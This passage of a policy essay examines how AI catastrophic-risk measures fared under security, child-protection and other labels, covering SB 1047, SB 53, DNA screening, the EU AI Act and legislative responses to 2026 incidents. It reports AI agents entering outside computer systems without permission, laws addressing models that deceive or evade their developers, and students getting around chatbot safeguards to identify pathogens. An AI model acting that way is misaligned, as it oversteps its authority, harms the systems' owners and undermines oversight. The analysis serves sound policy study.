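The Defense Production Act itself remained popular. In April 2026 a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend it by five years. Trump used the Act to support mining and energy, and on 22 October 2026 he invoked it for oil, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. The reports ended anyway, which counts against the fourth prediction, that a measure's survival will depend on the politics of its label. A possible explanation is that the reports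 had a defence label only in law. Politically they were part of Biden's AI order, and no defence company seems to have needed them enough to object when they ended.

In June 2026 Trump revived part of the idea as a cybersecurity measure. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government 30 days to examine a new model before other trusted partners receive it. An earlier outline had allowed 90 days, and the final order prohibits licensing or preclearance requirements, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Officials are to use a classified test of models' cyber capabilities to decide which ones the scheme covers. This time the coverage did follow the label, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing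 biological viruses or deceiving its developer could fall outside the scheme.

The security label has supported stronger action than this. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The Service also describes a presidential memorandum, signed three days after the order, that requires the AI systems national security agencies adopt to be "controllable". That rule protects the government as a user of AI but does not cover models the agencies never adopt.

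### California changes the instrument

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that closely resembled the imaginary testing bill used to illustrate the predictions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed Wiener's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). An analysis of SB 53 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) describes both bills:

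| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Safety protocol, including a way to shut the model down completely | No equivalent duty |
| Release | Forbidden if the model posed an unreasonable risk | Allowed, with a published summary of the risk assessment |
| Outside check | Independent auditor | Developer describes how it uses outside assessors |
| Oversight | New Board of Frontier Models | Existing offices for emergencies, technology and law enforcement |
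| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% for repeat offences | $1 million |

SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the penalty for a first violation could have reached about $10 million even for the cheapest of these models.

SB 53 is openly a catastrophic-risk measure, not a relabelled one. The legislature's findings, in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), refer to catastrophic risk by name. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without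 meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

The purpose therefore stayed the same while the policy instrument changed, much as in Idaho. The law requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, but sets no standard for the plan, so a company can comply by publishing and following a weak one. Developers were already publishing reports on their models, and the law accepts these reports if they contain the required information. The familiar instrument came partly from the companies the law regulates, a possibility the first prediction leaves out.

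Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe but objected to regulating only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". His objection applies at least as well to SB 53, which he signed. That law has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. He could reply that the state's technology department must now advise the legislature each year on better definitions, and that poor targeting does less harm in a duty to publish than in a ban.

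The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also lists changes legislators made to SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For a company just above the new threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* called the bill the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047.

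Loss of control survived these changes, although the fifth prediction says that provisions serving only catastrophic risk will be dropped first in bargaining. Legislators mostly removed provisions that would have cost developers money or exposed them to punishment. But this isn't a good test of the prediction, because nearly everything in SB 53 serves catastrophic risk. The clearest exception is CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, which appeared in both bills and will be built only if the legislature funds it.

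Legislators also narrowed the definition of an incident that a developer must report. Theft of a model, or loss of control over one, counts only if it results in death or injury. If a model escaped and did little damage, the developer would normally have to report it only if the model had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke such deception. The state may therefore never hear about some of the near misses it could learn most from.

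However, large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The summary covers dangers that appear before release, including a model that evades oversight inside the company. A governor cannot cancel this requirement by executive order.

### Screening DNA orders

Companies that sell made-to-order DNA to laboratories can check whether an order matches a dangerous virus or toxin, and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. An industry consortium adopted common screening rules in 2009, and the US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010.

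AI gave people another reason to want DNA orders screened. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students got around chatbots' safeguards and identified four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. The chatbots also helped them find companies that might not screen orders. The researchers recommended strict screening of DNA orders as well as independent tests of AI models before release.

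Biden's 2023 executive order told the White House science office to write a framework for screening synthetic DNA purchases, and told agencies that fund biological research to make their grants conditional on it. The office published the framework in April 2024. From late April 2025, researchers spending federal money were supposed to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that followed it. Grant conditions are a research agency's usual tool, so the result fits the first prediction. The conditions don't apply to purchases made with private money.

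Screening did better than the training-run reports after Trump revoked the order. In May 2025 he signed an order on biological research that told the science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. In July his administration's AI Action Plan called for enforcing screening instead of relying on voluntary assurances. Trump opposed Biden's AI policy but adopted this part of it and asked for a stricter version, which supports the fourth prediction. But the science office missed its deadline, and laboratories did not know what the new requirement would be. A popular label helped keep the policy on the agenda but did not ensure that officials carried it out.

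Screening is a good example of the approach Whittlestone recommends because it serves two goals. A company checks the order itself, so screening could stop a terrorist, a careless student or, if one ever tried, an AI system acting on its own. It does nothing about cyberattacks or most other routes to catastrophe. But people worried about AI wanted screening to protect against dangerous biology, which is also its stated purpose, so they lost very little by having it passed under that label.

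However, relying on biology to explain AI risk can backfire. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, writes that warnings about AI and pathogens made the danger tangible to policymakers but made it seem too urgent to some of them. In his account, when evidence then suggested that the models of 2024 posed limited biological risk, the advocates who had relied on those warnings lost credibility. He still regards the long-term danger as real.

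### General-purpose models in a product-safety law

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and modelled it on EU product-safety law. Its strictest requirements depended on what a system was for. The maker of software that sorts job applicants, for example, would have to meet them before selling it. The proposal hardly covered the models that raised the most concern about catastrophe, because these were general-purpose models with no single use.

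Safety advocates mainly wanted to add rules for those models, according to Leicht. Near the end of the negotiations, they also found themselves helping a broad coalition save the whole bill. France, Germany and Italy had proposed in November 2023 to leave such models to codes of conduct, which would have removed most of what the advocates wanted.

The advocates largely succeeded. The final Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Its developer must evaluate the model (including by adversarial testing), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The Act's preamble mentions chemical, biological and nuclear risks as well as "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

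The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the state's expert working group, which pointed to the EU AI Act's flexible coverage. Besides applying the Act's threshold, European officials can consider what a model can do and how many businesses use it, and a scientific panel can alert them to a dangerous model below the threshold. SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable power.

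Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, describe the Act as focused on present harms rather than speculative future risks. That description fits most of the Act but not its chapter on general-purpose models.

The Act is the best counterexample to the predictions. Its coverage grew beyond what product safety would ordinarily justify, since a model can pose systemic risk before anyone has built a hazardous product with it. The rules for such models also survived late opposition from three large countries. The product-safety tradition gave the Commission the power to order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, which safety advocates would have struggled to get in a separate law.

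Two circumstances probably helped. ChatGPT appeared while the bill was still before the legislature, so supporters of rules for general-purpose models already had a bill to amend. Negotiators also discussed systemic risk openly, so supporters did not have to hide their purpose behind the bill's overall product-safety label.

Leicht thinks the Act hurt the advocates politically. It contains concessions to civil society groups that industry and many right-wing parties dislike, and he expects advocates to have trouble separating their contribution from the rest. Even so, the duties are harder to remove than an American executive order. The Commission would have to propose repealing them, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to agree. But the Commission could leave them in place and enforce them weakly.

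### Chatbots for children and pauses on data centres

Concern about children has produced AI laws quickly, but those laws contain little that would prevent a catastrophe. California's SB 243, which Newsom signed in October 2025, covers companion chatbots, which are designed for continuing personal conversation. Companies must have a procedure for users who mention suicide. Every three hours, they must remind users they know to be children that they are talking to a machine. Starting in July 2027, they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which has no reason to ask whether a model could help with a weapon or resist being switched off.

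On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill. It would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He feared that this could amount to a complete ban on children using them. The four Californian bills make a rough comparison possible:

| Stated concern | Bill with a safety condition on release | Bill that mainly requires disclosure and procedures |
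|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | SB 1047: vetoed | SB 53: signed |
| Child protection | AB 1064: vetoed | SB 243: signed |

The same governor decided all four bills within about a year. The outcomes varied with how strict each bill's duty was, not with its label. Four bills are too few to support a firm conclusion, and they differed in cost and scope. Even so, a safety condition on release does not necessarily become acceptable when its sponsors present it as a way to protect children.

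Two US senators, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, introduced an AI risk bill and a child-protection bill within a month of each other. The risk bill, introduced in September 2025, proposed that developers of the most advanced models take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment. The tests would cover loss of control. The child-protection bill, the GUARD Act, followed in October and would ban AI companions for minors and make chatbot companies verify users' ages. Each bill's measures matched its label even though the sponsors were the same, as the third prediction implies, but the senators probably wanted both sets of measures and were not disguising either.

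The child-protection label may do more to keep a law in force. *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA* (Adams, 2025) reported on 2 December 2025 that an addition to the annual defence bill might make many state child-protection laws moot. Nine days later Trump signed an order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). But he told the officials drafting a federal law not to propose overriding state laws on child safety or most of those on data centres. He made no such exception for laws on catastrophic risk. SB 243 therefore looked less likely than SB 53 to be overridden by federal law, which supports the fourth prediction.

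An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the final decision belongs to Congress and the courts. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a draft from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, takes another approach to labels by combining several subjects in one package. Its table of contents includes a report on the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), employment forecasts, and support for open-source software. Legislators with different priorities could vote for the package without agreeing on its main purpose.

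People oppose data centres because of electricity bills, water and noise, and local councils usually respond with their ordinary land-use powers. In August 2025, St Charles, Missouri, paused data-centre projects for a year after residents objected to one near the city's wells. In December, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national pause. He has also warned that people could lose control of AI, so at least one prominent supporter of a pause has catastrophic risk in mind.

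A council can delay a data center, but it has no authority over what a company trains there, and the company can often build elsewhere. A pause also usually has an end date, so its opponents may only have to wait. Like limits on grid connections, pauses in enough places might slow AI development in general, but they would not lead anyone to test a model.

### Chip controls and the renamed institutes

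Some people worried about catastrophe support American limits on chip exports to China, officially a security measure, because they hope to slow a rival in a dangerous race. The limits don't restrict what American developers do with the same chips. They remained in place after a change of president, but in December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell one of its more powerful chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue.

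Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Under this narrower name, it still tests advanced models and funds research on keeping them under human control.

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and kept testing models with developers' consent. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change, he complained that regulations had been used "under the guise of national security". A security label can thus lose its value once opponents see it as a pretext.

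### How the predictions did

| Case | 1: the instrument is a familiar one | 3: coverage shrinks to the label | 4: survival depends on the label | 5: provisions only for catastrophe go first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-run reports | Supported: industrial survey | Against: tests of self-replication stayed | Against: revoked while the Act stayed popular | No test: no legislative bargaining |
| SB 53 | Partly supported: existing offices and companies' own documents | No test: the law names the risk | Too early | Against: loss of control stayed |
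| DNA screening | Supported: grant condition | Supported: biology only, as intended | Partly supported: outlived Biden's order, then stalled | No test: no legislative bargaining |
| EU duties on models | Mixed: new duties, familiar power of recall | Against: coverage grew | Too early | Against: survived late opposition |
| Chatbot rules | Supported: notices and procedures | Supported: no tests for catastrophe | Supported so far: exempt from Trump's plan | No test: nothing to drop |
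| Data-centre pauses | Supported: building pause | Supported: no tests of models | Too early | No test: nothing to drop |

The first prediction did best, but some of the resemblances may be visible only in hindsight, because nobody listed each agency's usual tools in advance. The third prediction has less support than it appears to, because most sponsors of chatbot rules and data-centre pauses never sought protection from catastrophe, and their measures could not lose a goal they never had.

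The fifth prediction failed both times it was tested. But in Sacramento and Brussels, supporters had said openly what the provisions on loss of control were for, and could defend them. None of the five cases clearly tests the prediction for sponsors who have kept that purpose quiet. If anything, the cases suggest that naming the risk helps provisions against it survive, though openly labelled bills may also attract more determined supporters.

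### Other explanations for the outcomes

Industry opposition explains California's results better than labels do. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, reported staunch resistance to SB 1047 from many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI. The bill would have let the attorney general hold developers liable for harm by models under their direct control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). One leading developer, Anthropic, supported SB 53, while two business groups opposed it outright and three others opposed it unless it was amended. The committee itself connected the cuts to such opposition, and AB 1064, which technology companies also fought, failed under a different label. Lobbying explains the European result less well, because companies also fought the rules for general-purpose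 models there and lost.

A change of government explains the end of the training-run reports. In July 2024, the Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order. The Commerce Department published its defence reasons for the reports two months later, too late to influence that promise. But a new government doesn't always discard its predecessor's policy. Leicht noted that Britain's Labour government had mostly upheld the Conservatives' commitments on AI safety.

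The legal form of a measure also matters. Biden's reporting duty depended on an executive order and ended with it. DNA screening also depended on executive action, and it stalled. The Californian and European duties are in legislation and were still in force in 2026. The effects of legal form and label are hard to separate, because the two American measures with a security label were both executive measures. A national defence statute that required reports on training runs would be a better test of the fourth prediction.

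Leicht himself blames timing, arguing that advocates tried to regulate dangers that had not yet appeared, so the costs came first and opponents organised. He would have concentrated on building institutions such as the safety institutes, which met less resistance and could advise governments when the dangers became clearer. He concedes that his argument is weaker if dangerous abilities arrive suddenly, without smaller disasters as a warning. The institutes' survival under new names supports his argument. He also warned in December 2024 that SB 1047 had galvanised an opposition, which did return to fight SB 53.

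But SB 53 passed, and SB 1047 may have helped. After the veto, Newsom appointed the expert working group. One of its three leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had criticised SB 1047. The group recommended transparency and incident reporting, and Wiener put some of its recommendations into SB 53. SB 53 was weaker than SB 1047, but it still named catastrophic risk openly, and it became law within a year of the earlier bill's failure. Nobody can know whether the legislature would have passed SB 53 without that defeat, or whether a bill under another label would have achieved more.

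## Evidence from crises that forced attention to AI

A disaster can help a proposal, much as ChatGPT's success helped the European rules on general-purpose models. A focusing event is a sudden, harmful and visible event that draws attention to a problem, like the near miss outside the school. ChatGPT's success was sudden and visible but not obviously harmful. The AI incidents of summer 2026 fit the definition better, and they provide a test of the second prediction, that legislators will adopt a solution that existed before the problem became prominent.

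### Why some disasters change policy

The political scientist Thomas Birkland compared the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997). He defines a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests that worse may follow, and mainly affects one place or group. Officials and the public also learn of it at about the same time, so officials cannot settle on an explanation before anyone asks for one.

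Damage and deaths explain only part of the attention a disaster gets. Birkland's model, summarised in lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, adds the disaster's scope, press coverage, how many people mobilise to discuss it, and their attitude towards existing policy. The model fits earthquakes better than hurricanes because earthquakes involve more politics. Hurricanes had no group comparable to the seismologists and engineers who had organised to reduce earthquake damage and who, from 1977, had a federal programme to defend and improve.

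The slides also compare what witnesses told Congress. At hearings on hurricanes, witnesses talked mostly about disaster relief, whether or not a storm had just struck. At general hearings on earthquakes, they talked mostly about the federal programme, but after a particular earthquake they talked mostly about relief. Even an organised field may therefore spend the period of greatest attention on helping victims instead of on prevention.

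Oil spills and nuclear accidents are different because people can blame a company. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989, environmental groups were ready to use the event. Congress had argued about a comprehensive oil-spill law for more than ten years, and passed one in August 1990. Nuclear accidents also mobilised people, but critics and the industry were so far apart that they disagreed about what an accident had shown. After Three Mile Island, critics could point to the melted fuel, and the industry to the containment building, which had held.

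*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) reports that most focusing events change the dominant issues in their field. They can also mobilise interest groups, which often try to expand or contain the issue. A crisis would therefore probably help AI safety advocates most if they had already organised, but it would also prompt opponents to call it an isolated failure.

### ChatGPT and the first policy window

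Cheung (2024) observes in *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest* that ChatGPT surprised even some experts. Officials and the public learned about it at the same time. Unlike an oil spill, it left no visible physical damage and no obvious group of victims, so people had to argue about what it meant for the future. Framing therefore had an unusually large influence on the response.

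Britain is the best-studied case. In March 2023 its government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new law. By November it had hosted a summit on the dangers of the most advanced models and founded a safety institute. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, concludes that Britain changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis and the framing of AI as a threat to humanity. She treats the power to set the agenda for digital technology as a distinct kind of power that can reduce or worsen the technology's effects.

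The timing fits her argument, but the sense of crisis and the threat frame arrived together, so one country's history can hardly show how much each contributed. The British case does show that a government can respond to talk of catastrophe that hasn't been relabeled as a different problem. The institute it created tests for some of the dangers that caused the alarm, though it cannot stop a company from releasing a model.

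The first international responses were also mild. Ulnicane's *Governance fix* examines three: the G7's Hiroshima process, reports by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and the British summit. None put a binding duty on developers.

In December 2024 Leicht judged that this policy window had been "too small for the ambitions thrown at it". He doubted that two years of campaigning had much improved the chances of a comprehensive safety law by 2028, because medium-sized harms would probably have drawn attention to the danger anyway. Meanwhile, opponents had learned from the campaign who their allies were and which arguments worked.

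His case for building institutions first and leaving binding rules until later is weaker, as he concedes, if danger arrives without a warning. Advocates who believed that they would get only one chance should, if anything, have asked for more. An invented example shows how much depends on this point. Suppose that an early campaign has a 10% chance of winning an adequate law. If it fails, a second campaign after a warning has a 35% chance, because opponents have organised. If advocates wait, their only campaign after a warning has a 50% chance. If no warning comes before a catastrophe, neither later campaign takes place. With *p* as the probability of a warning, the chances of an adequate law are:

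*Acting early = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.35 × p*

*Waiting = 0.50 × p*

| Probability of a warning | Acting early | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 19% | 15% |
| 54% | 27% | 27% |
| 80% | 35% | 40% |

Waiting is better only if the probability of a warning is above about 54%. The result also depends on Leicht's view that an early failure damages later campaigns. If a failed campaign leaves the later campaign's chance of success at 50%, acting early is better at every value of *p*. A failure that produces useful drafts might even raise that chance.

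### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 the public learned that AI agents being tested had entered outside organisations' computer systems without permission. This was the kind of medium-sized harm Leicht had expected. It was sudden, had identifiable victims, and suggested that more capable agents might do worse. Other dangers, such as AI help with a biological weapon, may not be preceded by a timely warning.

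For a crisis to draw attention to AI, people also have to know that AI was involved. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a May attack on a software registry that independent researchers only later attributed to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI said it was investigating. Before the researchers' attribution, the attack could draw attention to computer security but not to AI.

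By 2026 many groups had proposals ready. In March Chatham House (2026), a British policy institute, advised governments to prepare for an AI crisis by agreeing on what would trigger emergency powers, developing ways to shut models down, and working out how to explain the crisis to the public. The blogger gabsherm, in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, argues that proposals written and relationships formed before a crisis almost entirely determine what crisis legislation contains. For example, the law on reporting cyberattacks that the US Congress passed in 2022 drew heavily on recommendations that a federal commission had published nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public.

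Another of the blogger's examples is the bank rescue that followed the financial collapse of 2008. Congress based it on a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months earlier. The proposal was to buy troubled assets, but the Treasury soon used much of the money to buy shares in banks instead. A ready-made plan can get a law passed quickly without determining how officials will use it. The blogger's examples are also all successes, a weakness they share with Riker's stories about framing.

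The main responses to the 2026 incidents include laws, bills and a voluntary commitment. The table lists the earliest clear version of each main provision.

| Response | Earlier version | Promoter then | Problem then |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813: state-approved auditors (signed 9 September) | March 2025 | Fathom and State Senator McNerney | Safety standards that would not hold back innovation |
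| California's AB 1405: register of auditors (signed 9 September) | February 2025 | Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan | Public trust in AI and its auditors |
| AI Kill Switch Act (reported 23 July) | SB 1047, 2024; FRONTIER Act, June 2026 | State Senator Wiener; Representative Obernolte | Catastrophic risk |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (reported 21 September) | No clear match | None | None |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (23–24 September) | Open letter of 2023, for the pause only | Future of Life Institute | Loss of control, lost jobs, propaganda |
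| White House accord (late September) | Executive order of June 2026, for the voluntary approach only | Trump administration | Cybersecurity without heavy regulation |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (1 October) | SB 1047, for civil liability only | State Senator Wiener | Catastrophic risk |

The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into AI companies and the new channel for talks between the United States and China do not test the prediction, because neither is a remedy yet.

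### How California's auditing laws began

SB 813 originally covered liability as well as safety. Under the March 2025 version, the attorney general would have authorised private organisations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product hurt somebody, its maker could have used the certificate as a defence in court, except against claims of intentional misconduct. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield". State Senator Jerry McNerney's office promoted the bill in *McNerney Introduces Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence* as a "third-way" model that would help California remain a leader in AI innovation.

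Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, estimated that only a handful of organisations, including itself, were qualified to certify AI, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Fathom therefore looks much like a member of an instrument constituency. But the bill also addressed catastrophic risks, by requiring certifiers to plan for biological and nuclear threats, model autonomy and the theft of models. Both the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people, opposed it.

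State-approved private experts remained central to the bill while much else changed. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) shows that by January the bill would have created a state commission on AI standards and that Fathom was still its source. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), describes standards for auditors and a higher status for those who can judge whether a system goes beyond what the law requires. By then, AI safety groups supported the bill and technology trade associations opposed it.

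AB 1405 began with a different problem, how the public could be sure that companies used AI safely. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes people beginning to ask this question and audits emerging as a way to build trust. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), the bill proposed an enrolment process and minimum standards for auditors. It passed the Assembly in June 2025 but stalled in a Senate committee that August, according to FastDemocracy.

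The two legislators had also linked their bills before the crisis. In June 2026, MLex reported their announcement that they were amending the bills to work together. On 22 June, Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation, wrote in support of both as companion measures.

The incidents then became a new reason for passing the bills. When Governor Newsom signed them on 9 September, he said that "recent incidents" had reinforced the need for safeguards (StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026)). McNerney had introduced his bill as a way to lead in innovation, but he now said people had learned that week that the most powerful systems were real threats to humanity (La Nación's *California cambia las reglas para auditar la inteligencia artificial*). OpenAI supported both bills, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association,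 objected to separate Californian standards (Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026)).

The laws are a poor match for the problem that Newsom mentioned, because a company could repeat the summer's mistakes without breaking either of them. They do not require any company to have an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, although under one of them an audit can help a company reduce its liability. The audits they cover assess compliance with state law. Auditors need not register until 2029, though on 18 September Newsom ordered agencies to meet some of the laws' deadlines about a year early.

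### Selected or created?

Both Californian laws support the second prediction, but the legislative calendar made that result likely. The session ended on 31 August, only weeks after the incidents became public, so a bill drafted from scratch had little chance of passing. Almost any law that a state enacts so soon after a crisis will contain ideas that predate it. The result also depends on whether the problem is defined as agents breaking into computers or as AI in general. The auditing bills came before public concern about such break-ins, but more than two years after ChatGPT had made AI prominent.

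It is also unclear how much the incidents helped the bills. The Senate passed SB 813 by 31–7 in January and approved the final text by 39–0 on 30 August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*. Support grew, but the text had also changed. In the Assembly, one committee approved the bill by 11–2 on 1 July and another by 11–3 on 13 August, so some opposition remained there.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 just before the incidents became public. The law requires major developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year. Pritzker said that AI was becoming more powerful and that states had to protect people because the federal government would not. Illinois, which openly presented its law as a safety measure, therefore adopted a stronger duty without a focusing event than California did with one.

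Opinion in the industry had been changing too. The Assembly committee's July analysis of SB 813 quotes a June essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He wanted qualified outsiders to test advanced models for risks including loss of control, and he wanted the release of unsafe models to be blocked. California might well have passed its auditing laws without the crisis. Evidence from two states is not enough to settle whether it would have, since the crisis could still have persuaded Newsom to sign a bill he would otherwise have vetoed.

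The federal bills are more inventive, though Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act combines ideas from two earlier bills. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down its AI in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Baeza Garcia (2026) reported it in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* as a response to the July incident. SB 1047 already required developers to be able to shut their models down. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Obernolte introduced in June, would let the Secretary of Commerce, rather than Homeland Security, suspend work on a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

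This also weakens Leicht's case against the early campaigns. SB 1047 failed, but it left later legislators a detailed text to use. The resemblance between the two texts does not prove that Lieu's staff copied SB 1047.

The superintelligence bill combines an earlier proposal with new ones. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, asked laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had safety rules in place. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that people who recklessly broke some of the rules could face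 up to 20 years in prison.

The incidents may have affected the bill's details. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists unauthorised access to secured systems among the criteria for superintelligence. The agents had just gained such access, though sponsors could also have taken the idea from older writing about AI risk.

The AI Agent Accountability Act, by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, has a stronger claim to being a new remedy. It could make both the builders and the business users of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. SB 1047 had included civil liability for developers, but its main concern was catastrophic harm, and it did not make their customers criminally liable. The Stop Rogue AI Act, by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, also responds closely to the events. It seeks national standards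 for finding, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents on government and company networks, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026). The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which already writes standards in other areas, would write them.

Governors and presidents can act faster than legislatures. Newsom's order of 18 September also raised the possibility of putting state-approved verifiers inside AI companies and requiring a kill switch that the government could check. Both ideas go further than the laws he had signed nine days earlier. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that in Washington, by contrast, leading AI executives met Trump in late September and endorsed self-regulation over government oversight. Trump's June order had already ruled out mandatory licences, so the crisis had not changed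 the administration's preferred policy instrument.

So far, the solutions enacted in response to the crisis have mostly been ones that already existed, while legislators have added new details to bills that have not passed. This supports the second prediction, although new ideas have had only a few months to become law.

### Labels after the incidents

Politicians began to speak directly about losing control of AI much more often. Hawley held a Senate hearing on "rogue" agents on 30 September and called for new regulation, which put him at odds with much of his party and the White House (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026)). In December Sanders called AI a national emergency and urged Congress to act before people lost the ability to control it, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Representative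 Ro Khanna reportedly planned a Human Control Over AI Act, and like the other two he did not need to present the danger as a different problem.

But a "rogue AI" bill can be narrow. Hawley and Murphy's bill deals with hacking, and Gottheimer and Lawler's with network security. Neither would obviously require a developer to test a model for help with biological weapons, or to check before deployment whether it deceives its operators. The visible harm was a computer intrusion, so cybersecurity remedies seemed natural even to people who spoke openly about control. The third prediction is that coverage will shrink to what the label justifies. The memory of a particular event may narrow coverage in the same way as a label that sponsors choose.

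The older labels also kept their support. On 10 September, the day after he signed the auditing laws, Newsom signed SB 1119, which requires independent child-safety audits of companion-chatbot operators. California had therefore made audits compulsory for child protection but only regulated auditors for AI in general. This is better evidence of the child-protection label's strength than Newsom's earlier decisions were, although a child-safety audit is probably cheaper and less threatening to a developer than a test that could block a model's release.

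The labels even overlapped within one bill. The version of SB 813 that the Assembly committee considered in July would have had a proposed e-Safety Advisory Commission write AI safety standards, if a separate child-safety bill created the commission. That bill became law. The title of the enacted SB 813, as listed in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, mentions only verification organisations.

Electricity also remained important. In November, voters approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. On 9 November the Senate voted 73–25 to advance a bill on energy permits that would also protect other customers from some of the cost of supplying data centres. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but the question combined the two, so it is unclear how many were thinking about loss of control.

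The Congress that meets in January 2027 will provide a better test of the second prediction than the laws of September 2026, because drafters will have had months to devise something new. Unpassed bills expire when the old Congress ends, and Sanders has said he will introduce his again. Democrats won majorities in both houses, but Trump can still veto their bills. If legislators still pass a shutdown power or an audit duty that closely follows a text from before July 2026, the prediction will have held even without a rush to legislate.
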